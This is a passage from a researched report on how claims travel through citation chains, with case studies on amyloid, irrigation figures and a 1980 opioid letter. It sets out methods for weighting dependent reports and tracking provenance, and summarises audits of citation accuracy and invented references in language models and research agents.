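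Amplification is the growth of support through papers that contain no data on the claim. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations rose sevenfold, to 636, while supportive citation paths rose 777-fold, to 220,553, compared with 28 paths for the critical view. One review article lay on 63% of all paths, and four reviews by the same research group lay on 95%. Those reviews directed readers to the supportive data and away from the rest.

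The third distortion, invention, covers several ways of creating a fact through citation. Researchers suggested in one early paper that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. Others later cited that paper when stating as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Greenberg calls this transmutation. Of 37 citations for this idea about timing, nine were to papers that contained nothing about it. Some authors also cited conference abstracts as if they were full papers, so findings without published methods entered the literature as established.

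Authors can also cite a paper for nearly the opposite of what it found. One team found no beta amyloid in three of five patients and found it in only a "few fibres" in the other two. Three later papers cited this result as confirmation, and over ten years those citations grew into 7,848 supportive paths. Greenberg concedes that people may read such data differently. A second investigator checked the extracted text and citations for 17% of the papers, including all those with primary data, but much of the analysis still depends on one expert's reading.

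Greenberg also obtained nine successful grant proposals from the US National Institutes of Health and found citation bias or invention in eight.

Leng (2018), in *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence*, found similar bias in research on diet and heart disease. By 1968, four randomised trials had tested whether people who already had heart disease benefited from eating less fat or different fats. One trial's author concluded that they did, and the authors of the other three concluded that they did not. Leng collected 62 reviews that cited these trials and measured how fully they had used them:

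density = citations made ÷ (number of reviews × number of trials) = 121 ÷ (62 × 4) ≈ 0.49.

The reviewers made about half of the possible citations. Of the 28 reviews that supported changing the diet, 23 cited only the favourable trial. This pattern isn't visible in the totals for the whole network, because the favourable trial received 57 citations and the other three trials received 64 combined.

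### Irrigation's 40% and 70%

Puy and colleagues applied the method to two claims that appear in the opening lines of many papers on water: that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops, and that it accounts for 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. The citation network for the crop claim has 764 documents and 660 citations, and the one for the water claim has 2,926 documents and 2,803 citations.

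About 30% of the documents in each network are terminal nodes, which makes it look as if many people had confirmed the numbers independently. Only about 1.5% of those terminal documents, roughly three for food and 13 for water, contain supporting data.

| Where citation paths end | Food (40%) | Water (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| A document without the number | about 40% | about 30% |
| A document with the number but no data or citation | about 40% | about 30% |
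| Total without support | about 80% | about 60% |

Another 11% of paths end in documents that Puy and colleagues could not obtain. Some of the documents without a citation may also rest on data that they don't cite, since policy documents rarely give a source for either number. Citing a source that doesn't contain the number is harder to excuse. At least six documents cite a 2014 United Nations report for the 40% figure, which doesn't appear in the report.

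To find out who had spread the numbers, Puy and colleagues gave each document an amplification index, the number of citation paths that start there and don't lead to primary data. The average was 1.3 for food and 1.8 for water. The highest score, 39, went to a document that gave 23 citations for the 70% figure.

The earliest primary source found for the 40% figure is a 1970s book by L'vovich, which contains a forecast that irrigation would need to supply 40% of the world's grain in 2000. The forecast was about grain, not all crops, and only one document in the network cites the book.

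The most cited source is Aquastat, a database run by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Its data on irrigated grain cover 47 countries, none in Europe or the Americas, and have not changed since 1995. Its water data support the 70% figure, but only as an average weighted by each country's water use.

Along about 9% of citation paths, a hedged or approximate number becomes a firm one, and along about 8% the reverse happens. Authors also confuse water withdrawn, some of which flows back into rivers, with water consumed, which does not. *Evaluation of drip and flood irrigated treatments under varying heat stress*, a wheat study from January 2026, opens by attributing about 70% of freshwater "consumption" to agriculture, though it may have been written before Puy and colleagues published.

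Puy and colleagues then recalculated both numbers from the available data. They estimated irrigation's share of a grain such as wheat as

share = (irrigated yield × irrigated area) ÷ (irrigated yield × irrigated area + rainfed yield × rainfed area).

Estimates of the rainfed area range from 700 million to 1,600 million hectares. If 350 million irrigated hectares yield 4.5 tonnes each and rainfed land yields 3.5 tonnes per hectare, irrigated land produces 39% of the total with the smallest rainfed area and 22% with the largest. When Puy and colleagues varied all the inputs, the share for wheat and maize ranged from 18% to 50% and was below 40% in four-fifths of the simulations. Irrigation's share of water withdrawals ranged from 45% to 90%.

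They conclude that even these ranges probably understate the uncertainty, and that more detailed models are unlikely to narrow the ranges. They recommend adopting policies that would work whatever the true numbers are, and paying more attention to local conditions than to global averages.

### A letter about hospital patients

In 1980, the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick. They had looked through the records of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. They found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it. They concluded that addiction is rare in medical patients with no history of addiction, despite the wide use of narcotics in hospitals.

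In *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017) found 608 later publications that cited the letter. Eleven other letters from the same period had a median of 11 citations. Two reviewers independently judged how each publication had described the 1980 letter. Of the 608, 439 (72%) used it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (81%) did not mention that the letter's patients were in hospital. Citations rose noticeably after OxyContin, a long-acting opioid, came onto the market in 1995. By then, doctors were prescribing opioids for chronic pain, often to people who took them at home for long periods, and the letter contained no evidence about such use.

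A path-termination measure would miss this problem, because the chain ends at a letter that reports real observations and contains a sentence much like the claim. The error is that "rare in hospital patients" became "rare", which only someone who reads both documents will notice. The letter's evidence was also weak. According to CBS News, David Juurlink, who led the analysis, said hospital databases in 1980 were too limited to rule out cases that appeared after patients went home.

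Juurlink also thought it "difficult to overstate" the letter's role in persuading doctors that opioids were safe. In *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, Becker and Fiellin (2017) doubted that the letter had a profound effect on medical care by itself. A citation graph can't settle that disagreement, because it records what authors cited and not what persuaded doctors.

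Smaller losses of detail are common. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) mentions a hand check of 3,347 citing claims in leading psychology journals, in which about 19% left out an important nuance or misrepresented the cited work. Chen and colleagues automated a similar comparison for about 13 million pairs of sentences. For each citing sentence, their program found the closest match among the cited paper's findings and scored their agreement from 1 to 5. Most scores were around 3.5.

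They also found what they call a telephone effect. Authors who cited both an original paper and an intermediary that cites it described the original less faithfully than authors who cited only the original. The less accurate the intermediary was, the less accurate their descriptions were. Intermediaries can therefore introduce errors even when authors also cite the original.

### What could someone training a model use?

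Graphs like these provide a ground truth for chains, which a program can use to grade a model's answers. A developer could give a model one of the documents in the water network, ask where its 70% figure comes from, and compare the answer with the recorded path. Puy and colleagues have published their datasets and code, which makes this practical. However, a model might have read the study during training and remember the answer. Researchers have also built such graphs for only a few claims, mostly in medicine and environmental science, so a model that does well on them might do worse on news or history.

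The studies also show how links fail, and some failures take much more reading to detect than others:

| Failure | What a checker has to read |
|---|---|
| The cited document doesn't contain the claim | The cited document |
| The chain stops at an assertion with no data | The last document in the chain |
| A hedged statement becomes a firm one | The citing and cited sentences |
| A limit on the finding disappears, as with the opioid letter | Both documents, with some knowledge of the subject |
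| Authors cite relays instead of data | Every document on the path |
| Authors leave out contrary data | All the literature on the claim, including papers nobody cites |

The first three would be the easiest to build into a reward. Citation bias is harder because the fault lies in missing citations. A model could trace all four supportive papers on beta amyloid perfectly and never mention the six critical ones. To penalise that, a developer would need a list of the documents the model should have found. Models can also cite papers that don't exist, a failure these studies didn't cover.

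Building such graphs by hand takes a lot of work. The searches by Puy and colleagues returned 6,824 references, fewer than half of which contained either claim. They had to check each reference, by program or by close reading, and then record how the author had worded and supported the number. Greenberg notes that software can find the most influential papers and measure amplification once the network exists, but somebody has to read carefully to identify primary data and invention. Clark and colleagues hoped their micropublication format would spread this work among authors, who would each build a small part of the network by citing individual claims in a common format.

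Language models could now do much of the reading. But if a model builds the graph, its mistakes enter the answer key, and a second model trained on it would learn to repeat them. A sensible compromise might be for people to check a random sample of links and every terminal node that supposedly contains data. In the irrigation networks, that would be fewer than 20 documents.

### An unsupported claim may still be true

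None of these graphs shows that a claim is false. Greenberg, for example, ran no experiments on whether muscle fibres produce beta amyloid. In the irrigation study, 95% of the simulations put agriculture's share of water withdrawals between 70% and 85%. The 70% figure may therefore be roughly right, or even a little low, although about 60% of the citation paths behind it end without support. A model that learned to treat every unsupported path as a sign that a claim is false would misjudge this figure.

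Surgeons often remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs, in the belief that this helps patients live longer. Treasure and colleagues examined the references in 51 follow-up studies of such patients (*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, 2014). They found just two citations of the only study that compared patients with and without the operation, but 14 of the 51 papers cited a 1944 lecture with no real bearing on the practice. This suggests that authors had copied the reference from one another.

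Treasure suspects that many of the survivors would have lived as long without surgery, because surgeons choose patients whose cancer is progressing slowly. The citation graph can't show whether that is right, so Treasure looked to a randomised trial that was then recruiting patients to test it. Until results from such a trial were available, a model asked whether the operation prolongs life could accurately have answered that the belief rested almost entirely on studies without a comparison group, but it would have had no basis for answering "false".

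## How much does another report from the same origin add?

A citation graph can show that six pages about a bridge go back to two people, but a reader still needs to know how much confidence those two people's word deserves. Another report adds nothing to that confidence if it is an exact copy, counts fully as new evidence if it is independent, and adds an amount in between if it shares some of an earlier report's errors, depending on how closely the errors are related.

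### Adding up independent reports

In logarithms, the earlier formula for updating odds, known as Bayes' rule, becomes a sum:

log-odds after = log-odds before + log(strength of report 1) + log(strength of report 2) + …

The sum is correct only if the reports' errors are unrelated. For example, if the beam is cracked, the engineer must be equally likely to notice the crack whether or not the inspector did.

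Suppose anyone who examines the beam judges it correctly 65% of the time, whether or not it is cracked. A report of a crack is then about 1.86 times (0.65 ÷ 0.35) as likely if there is a crack as if there is none. The natural logarithm of 1.86 is 0.62, so each independent report of a crack adds 0.62 to the log-odds of a crack.

A reader who starts at even odds and treats all six pages as independent adds 0.62 six times and ends up 98% sure of the crack. But only the inspector and the engineer examined the beam, so the reader should add 0.62 only twice, which gives 78%. Counting all six pages puts the chance of a sound beam at about 2%, when it should be about 22%.

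Reports carry more weight when there are more ways to be wrong. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, write the shift from one report as

log(*r* ÷ (1 − *r*)) − log(probability that a mistaken source would give this particular answer),

where *r* is the source's reliability. For a yes-or-no question there is only one wrong answer, so the second term is zero. If the inspector instead gives the crack's width, and mistakes are spread evenly over ten wrong widths, a report that is right 65% of the time favours the stated width over any one alternative by about 19 to 1.

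### When reports share part of their error

Reports from the same origin can each involve a separate judgment. Suppose the inspector had published only a photograph of the beam, and three engineers each used it to judge whether the beam was cracked. A shadow in the photograph could mislead all three, but each engineer could also make a separate mistake. Asking more engineers helps correct for the separate mistakes but not for the shadow.

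Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this problem for numerical estimates, such as the width of the crack, with errors that follow a normal distribution. If *k* estimates are equally precise and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, together they are worth

*k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

independent estimates. The formula gives *k* when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. At a correlation of 0.3, three estimates are worth 1.9 independent ones and six are worth 2.4. No number of estimates is ever worth more than 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3.

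*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) shows where this limit comes from. If the photograph's error has variance σ² and each engineer's own error has variance ν², the average of *m* estimates has an error variance of σ² + ν²/*m*. Adding engineers shrinks only the second term. The formula matches a correction that survey statisticians have used since the 1960s, but it is exact only for normal errors that are all equally correlated.

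For yes-or-no reports, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculate exact weights from a model with three layers:

1. There is a hidden state, such as whether the beam is cracked.
2. Each source has a reading of that state, which is right with probability *a*. In the example, this is what the photograph seems to show.
3. Each source produces several child reports. Each one repeats the reading, but flips it with probability *e*. These are the engineers' judgments.

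Shao and colleagues keep every single report 65% reliable and vary the correlation between reports from one source. At a correlation of 0.3, *a* is about 0.75 and *e* about 0.20, so the photograph is misleading a quarter of the time and each engineer misreads it a fifth of the time. The probability that all three engineers report a crack is then

*a*(1 − *e*)³ + (1 − *a*)*e*³ ≈ 0.387 if the beam is cracked, and

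(1 − *a*)(1 − *e*)³ + *ae*³ ≈ 0.135 if it is sound.

In the first line, either the photograph is right and everyone reads it correctly, or it is wrong and everyone misreads it. The second line covers the other two cases, where the photograph is right and everyone misreads it, or it is wrong and everyone reads it correctly. Dividing 0.387 by 0.135 gives a strength of about 2.87, which has a logarithm of 1.05. One independent report adds 0.62, so three agreeing engineers count as about 1.70 independent reports.

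From even odds, the three reports raise belief in the crack to 74%. Belief would be 87% if the reports were independent, and 65% if two of them were copies. The second engineer adds about half as much as an independent report would, and the third adds less than a fifth. A thousand more engineers who saw the same photograph and agreed would barely raise belief, because it can't exceed 75%, the reliability of the photograph. The engineer who measured the beam separately would raise it much more, from 74% to 84%.

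The formula for normal errors gives 1.88 here instead of 1.70. The difference is small for three reports but grows as more are added. At the same correlation, the value of agreeing yes-or-no reports levels off at that of about 1.8 independent reports, compared with 3.3 for numerical estimates.

### Why not count each source once?

A common way to avoid double counting is to count each source once, however many reports come from it. This is exact only when the extra reports are full copies. When the reports are less than perfectly correlated, agreement between them is stronger evidence than a single report, so the rule discards some evidence.

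Shao and colleagues calculated how much this matters when two sources produce three reports each. The table shows the typical error of three rules, measured as the root-mean-square difference from the exact probability, in percentage points.

| Correlation within a source | Exact weight of three agreeing reports | Error if every report counts | Error if only the earliest report from each source counts | Error if each source's majority counts as one report |
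|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0 | 21 | 14 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 10 | 15 | 7 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 17 | 0 | 0 |

The top row describes reports that share a label but no errors. Three inspectors from the same firm who each examined the beam might be an example. Someone who counts their reports as one because they share a firm ignores two of the inspections.

The majority rule does better than the earliest-report rule because of how it treats disagreement. When two reports from a source say "cracked" and one says "sound", the exact calculation and the majority rule both give that source the weight of one report for "cracked", at every correlation below 1. The earliest-report rule counts the source for "sound" a third of the time, because the outvoted report is sometimes the first.

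A short program can compute the right answers in this model, so developers can use them to test language models or as training targets. In practice, nobody publishes the correlation between two newspapers' errors. People who combine sensor readings often don't know the correlation either, and they then use cautious methods that avoid double counting but lose some information. A language model could instead report a range. Three agreeing engineers count as between one and three independent reports, so belief in the crack should be between 65% and 87%. The dependency chain can help narrow this range. If it shows that two of the engineers merely quoted the third, belief should be 65%.

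### Keeping track of what depends on what

A reader has to know which reports share an origin to apply any of these discounts. Database researchers study a similar problem, because someone who finds an error in a record needs to know which results it affects. They call a result's history its provenance, and *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) explains the main ways to record it.

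The simplest way to report what a result rests on is to give its lineage, a list of every record that contributed to it. Suppose the engineer measured the beam a week after the inspector and found a wider crack. The claims "a beam was cracked" and "the crack had grown" now have the same lineage, the inspection report and the engineer's measurement. Lineage doesn't show that either document is enough for the first claim while the second needs both.

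*Why and Where* (Buneman et al., 2001) introduced why-provenance, which captures this difference. It lists a result's witnesses, and each witness is a set of records that together are sufficient for the result. "A beam was cracked" has two witnesses with one document each, while "the crack had grown" has one witness containing both documents.

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, go further and write the provenance of each result as a polynomial. A letter stands for each input, a plus sign joins alternatives, and multiplication joins inputs that are needed together. Let *i* be the inspection report, *m* the engineer's measurement and *c* the assumption that the county acted because of the beam's condition. If nobody disputes that the bridge closed, then:

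```
a beam was cracked              i + m
the crack had grown             i × m
the crack caused the closure    c × (i + m)
the blog post's statement       2i
```

The last line assumes that either newspaper alone would have been enough for the blogger. The 2 counts the routes to the claim, one through each newspaper, and the single letter means that both lead to the inspector. Adding the polynomials for all six pages that report the crack gives 6*i* + *m*, which means seven routes but only two origins.

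To withdraw an input, set its letter to zero. A result that becomes zero has lost its support:

| Statement | Without the inspection report | Without the measurement | Without the assumption about the county |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beam was cracked | supported | supported | supported |
| The crack had grown | unsupported | unsupported | supported |
| The crack caused the closure | supported | supported | unsupported |
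| The blog post's statement | unsupported | supported | supported |

Witnesses alone would be enough for this table. The polynomial also records the number of routes and how often each one uses an input. Substituting true or false for the inputs shows what still holds after one is withdrawn, and substituting whole numbers counts copies. Green and colleagues wanted to use polynomials to pass on deletions and to decide what to trust when separate databases share data. But a polynomial doesn't measure the strength of evidence, so reading the 6 in 6*i* + *m* as six times the evidence would be double counting.

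An older, related method in artificial intelligence is the truth maintenance system, a program that records the reasons for each conclusion another program draws. Early systems kept a single consistent set of beliefs, which made it hard to compare rival explanations. De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, instead gave each conclusion a label listing the smallest sets of assumptions from which it follows. If the documents count as assumptions too, the label for "the crack caused the closure" contains {*c*, *i*} and {*c*, *m*}. The conclusion still holds if the system finds a set in the label whose members are all still accepted.

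Labels also deal with contradictions. Suppose a county official says that the bridge closed only because of a flood warning, and let *f* be the assumption that the official is right. Since *c* and *f* can't both be true, the system records the pair as a "nogood", a combination to avoid, and removes from the labels any set that contains both, without having to choose between them. A reader who accepts *c* and a reader who accepts *f* can each see what follows from their own assumption, and both still have the evidence that the beam was cracked. De Kleer had needed something similar to find faults in electronic circuits, where each assumption was that one component worked, and a contradiction with the measurements narrowed down which component had failed.

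### Finding copies that nobody admits to

All of these records leave out links that nobody wrote down. Websites often copy without saying so. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues) gives the premature obituary of Steve Jobs as an example of a false story that spread across many sources.

Shared errors can reveal copying. Two careful guidebooks will give the same opening year for most bridges because both are right. But there are many wrong years, so two independent authors would rarely pick the same one. Treasure applied similar reasoning to the 14 papers on lung surgery that all cited the same irrelevant lecture.

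Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, turn this into a calculation. Let ε be the probability that an independent entry is wrong, *n* the number of possible wrong values and *c* now the share of entries that a copier copies. Each entry multiplies the odds of copying by

- (1 − ε + *c*ε) ÷ (1 − ε) if the two sources share a true value,
- (*cn* + ε − *c*ε) ÷ ε if they share a false value, and
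- 1 − *c* if their values differ.

Suppose that authors get 20% of opening years wrong, that each bridge has ten equally likely wrong years and that copiers copy 80% of their entries. A shared correct year then multiplies the odds by only 1.2, a shared wrong year multiplies them by about 40, and a disagreement divides them by five. If the chance of copying was 10% before anyone compared the two guidebooks, ten entries could lead to very different conclusions:

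| Ten entries in two guidebooks | Probability of copying |
|---|---|
| Ten shared correct years | 41% |
| Nine shared correct years and one shared wrong year | 96% |
| Eight shared correct years and two different years | 2% |

But this calculation requires knowing which years are wrong, and that is often what the reader wants to find out. Dong and colleagues' program therefore estimates who copied whom, gives suspected copies less weight in a vote on the right values, re-estimates the copying using the winning values, and repeats until the results stop changing.

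In one example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. Source 1 is right about all five. Sources 4 and 5 copied from source 3, with a few changes, and a simple majority vote gets three of the researchers wrong. A program that estimates copying at first puts the chance of it between sources 1 and 2 at 87%, because they agree on three employers. Once the program classifies those three values as true, the estimate falls to 18%. For sources 3, 4 and 5, which share false values, it stays at 97% or more. With these estimates, the vote gets four researchers right, and a version that also estimates each source's accuracy gets all five.

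This method needs many entries to compare. Six pages about one bridge closure would provide little evidence of copying unless they shared something odd, like the same misspelling of the inspector's name. The method also works less well for common mistakes. If an old sign on a bridge shows the wrong year, two writers could easily repeat it independently. Dong and colleagues make the same point about out-of-date values, and one of their extensions treats a shared false value as weaker evidence of copying when that value is common.

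The basic calculation doesn't show who copied from whom either, but accuracy can be a clue. If a guidebook is usually careless but very accurate on the entries it shares with another, it probably copied those entries.

### Independent and still wrong

Independent reports can still be weak evidence. Suppose each of the two passers-by on the riverbank is right 55% of the time. If both report a crack, belief rises from 50% to only 60%, less than the 65% from the inspector alone. If each passer-by were right only half the time, even a hundred such reports would add nothing. A single specialist who is right 95% of the time outweighs four independent people who are each right 65% of the time.

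Voting among independent sources works only if each source is more likely to give the true value than any particular false one. Dong and colleagues call such sources "good". On a yes-or-no question, a good source is right more than half the time. If independent sources are right less than half the time, for example because they all mistake rust stains for cracks, their agreement should make a reader less confident in what they report.

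People can also share a bias without sharing a document. The inspector and the engineer may have trained at the same school or used the same faulty model of gauge. A citation graph would show no link between them, so their reports would look independent. If the common training gave their errors a correlation of 0.3, the two reports would count as about 1.5 independent ones under Shao and colleagues' model, and belief in the crack would be 72% instead of 78%.

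The same applies when several language models read the evidence. Shao and colleagues cite research showing that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors, even when they come from different companies. So if three models all conclude that the engineer's measurement is independent of the inspector's report, their agreement may add little to one model's judgment.

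## Do the sources a model cites support what it says?

Weighing reports is pointless if the cited pages don't contain what a model attributes to them. In a 2026 audit of research agents, the pages that leading models cited backed the specific claim only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model, even though nearly all the links worked and most of the pages were on the right topic.

### How to score support

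Most measures of support go back to a test that Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A statement *s* is "attributable to identified sources" if an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to *P*, *s*", where *P* is the cited passage.

In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a model answers "he was 25 years old", and the reader first has to work out the full meaning, that George Harrison was 25 when the album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A passage that gives Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date supports this, even though the reader has to subtract one from the other. In judging support, Rashkin and colleagues deliberately don't consider whether the passage is true or whether the source is any good.

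Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) automated the test in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, which introduced a benchmark called ALCE. A second model takes the reader's place and decides whether the cited text entails the sentence. ALCE has two scores for citations:

- **Citation recall** is 1 for a sentence if its cited passages, joined together, entail it. Otherwise it is 0.
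- **Citation precision** is 1 for a citation if the sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if it does not entail the sentence by itself and the other citations still entail the sentence without it.

Suppose a model writes "An inspector and an engineer both found a crack in the beam" and cites the inspection report, the engineer's measurement and the council's maintenance schedule, which doesn't mention a crack. The three pages together entail the sentence, so recall is 1. Precision depends on each page:

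| Cited page | Does it entail the sentence alone? | Do the other two entail it? | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection report | no | no | 1 |
| Engineer's measurement | no | no | 1 |
| Maintenance schedule | no | yes | 0 |

Average precision is therefore 2/3. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) combines the two scores as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.8 here.

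The precision rule can wrongly give a score of 0 to a page that supports only part of a sentence. Suppose an inspection report supports all of "The beam is cracked and the bridge is closed", and a traffic notice supports only the second half. The notice scores 0 because it isn't enough alone and the report is enough without it. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes this error and avoids it by splitting sentences into single claims. The error matters for a dependency chain because the notice might be the only independent evidence that the bridge closed.

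An answer can also get a high citation score without being useful. Gao and colleagues found that a system could get almost perfect citation scores by copying the first two sentences of the top search result and citing it. They needed a separate score for correctness to catch this.

### References that do not exist

Some citations can't support a claim because the source never existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the links in answers from ten systems by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They counted a link as invented if it didn't open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page.

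By that measure, the share of invented links ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search to 13.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research. Of the links from OpenAI's deep research agent, 10.1% were dead, but only 3.5% were invented. The other dead links led to real pages that had since gone offline. The archive had no trace of any dead link from GPT-4.1 or the search versions of GPT-4o, which suggests that these models made up the addresses instead of copying them from search results. Rao and colleagues consider their figures lower bounds, but the archive is incomplete, so some of the "invented" pages may have existed.

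Those models date from 2024 and 2025. On a second set of questions, written by experts in 32 fields, 8.5% of GPT-5.1's links did not open, nor did 9.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 4.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. When the three models could call a link checker and correct their answers, the share of confirmed dead links fell below 1%. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, also called the checker but kept proposing links that the checker had already rejected.

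People also paste invented references into scientific papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 111 million references with scholarly databases. A few titles failed to match even before language models, because databases are incomplete and software misreads references, so they counted only the rise above that earlier rate. By August 2025, the excess ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a server for biology preprints, to 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts mainly social science. Assuming the trend continued to the end of the year, they estimate 146,932 invented references in 2025 across four collections. Most affected papers had only a few. Journals rarely caught them, and 85.3% of the invented references in a sample of bioRxiv preprints remained in the published versions.

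An audit in *The Lancet* gives a much lower count. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), it found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers, and the share of papers affected rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. Maxim Topaz, who led the audit, told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers. Topaz began the work after an editor noticed a false reference that an AI tool had inserted into one of Topaz's own commentaries.

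Both teams studied PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate that it gained 8,140 invented references in August 2025 alone, about twice what the *Lancet* team found over roughly three years. The *Lancet* team counted individual references that had failed several checks, whereas Zhao and colleagues counted everything above the old error rate. The true number is therefore very uncertain, but both teams found a steep rise from mid-2024. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) also reports a rise from small-scale hand checks, with 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

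Software can catch most fabricated references. In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) collected 957 references that the organisers of two conferences had judged fabricated. Most came from papers rejected by ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Their program detected 97.1% of the 957. It is much harder to detect a real page that doesn't support the sentence citing it.

### What audits of research agents find

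A deep research agent runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave 14 models search tools and 130 research questions. For each citation they checked whether the link opened, and a model judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The results for six of the models, published in May 2026, were:

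| Model | Link opens | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| OSS-120B (open weights) | 84% | 69% | 24% |

Developers have since released stronger models, so these percentages are a poor guide to the newest agents. The gap between the columns is more useful. It shows that readers who click a link and see a page on the right topic still know little about whether the page supports the sentence.

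Models' citations became less reliable when they searched more. When GPT-5.4 could make only two tool calls, such as searches, the pages it cited supported 79% of the statements it cited them for. With up to ten calls the figure was 46%, and with up to 150 it was 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58% over the same range. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models confuse facts when they have too many pages to combine.

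The scoring may explain part of the drop. Each page had to support the whole sentence by itself, so all three citations for the sentence about the inspector and the engineer would fail, although the sentence's ALCE recall is 1. An agent that reads more pages may write more sentences that need two pages to support them. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so some sentences may have been checked against a page that was not cited for them.

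In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for the step at which errors enter in three open-source systems. They compared each agent's sentences with the text that agent had received. In these systems, some agents read web pages, others write notes from those readings, and an "orchestrator" assembles the report. The orchestrator may never see the original page, only the notes that relay its content.

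Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sentences. In AI-Q, a system from Nvidia, the agent that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62% of sentences, and the agent that wrote notes from those summaries made them in 71%. The orchestrator introduced about 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. Roughly 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements its inputs did not support. In the rest, the inputs supported the statement, but the citation was missing or incomplete, so a reader could not trace the statement to its source. Hirsch and colleagues raised citation recall by 5 percentage points by telling the orchestrator to avoid uncited information and giving it excerpts from the pages instead of notes.

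### Relevant, but too weak

A page can be relevant and still not justify the strength of a claim. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, built a test called ForceBench from 198 pairs of claims. Both claims in a pair cite the same passage, but one is slightly stronger than the passage allows. The stronger claim can go too far in five ways:

| What changes | What the passage supports | The stronger claim |
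|---|---|---|
| Relation | A drug is associated with a side effect | The drug causes it |
| Certainty | Men may have been more susceptible to a plague | Men were more susceptible |
| Scope | A trial result for children with one form of a seizure disorder | The same result for all patients with the disorder |
| Number | An Ebola patient infects 1.5 to 2 others on average | An Ebola patient infects 2 others |
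| Time | A forecast or dated figure | A current fact |

Puy and colleagues traced the same kind of drift by hand in the irrigation literature. ForceBench tests whether a model judge detects it. A judge passes a pair only if it scores the supported claim strictly higher than the other claim. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, failed 47.2% of pairs when asked only whether the passage supported the claim, and 24.5% when asked whether the claim was stronger than the evidence.

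The first figure looks worse than it is, because the simple prompt allowed only three scores and ties count as failures. A judge that called both claims "partially supported" would fail. Wang and colleagues also chose passages with clear limits, so the test doesn't measure how often models overstate their sources. A developer can evidently halve this error by improving the question in the judge's prompt.

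### Right fact, wrong source

Suppose a model writes "According to the county, the bridge closed because of a cracked beam," but the county published nothing. A checker that pools all six pages will still pass the sentence, because the claim about the beam appears in each one. *ProvenanceGuard* (Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example, in which an agent credits a patient's chart with a finding about mortality that came from a clinical trial.

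Alvarez and colleagues' program first picks the source most likely to contain the claim, then checks whether that source supports it, and finally compares that source with the one the agent named. They planted 50 swapped sources in otherwise real agent records, and the program caught all of them. But on a harder set with many similar sources, it identified both the right source and its relation to the claim only 23% of the time. They did not measure how often agents name the wrong source on their own, because their recorded runs rarely combined different kinds of source.

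Scoring can also penalise a good citation. Benchmarks often list one correct location for each fact, but a long report may give the same number in a chart, a paragraph and a summary. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, looked for such copies in two benchmarks of long documents. In one, 19.5% of questions had a copy outside the listed location. In the other, a passage not marked as correct was enough to establish a required fact for 28% of questions. A language model did most of the labelling, and human reviewers who checked a sample thought it had missed some copies.

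Giving credit for copies of the listed passage reversed the order of 11% of the pairs among 65 competitive systems. In the full ranking, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th, and a small fine-tuned model rose from 20th to 4th. The old scoring had favoured systems that cited many passages, because they were more likely to cite the listed one.

Accepting any copy of the same information makes sense within one document, where it hardly matters whether a reader checks the chart or the paragraph, but less sense across documents, where one may be the original source and another may only repeat it.

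### How reliable are the judges?

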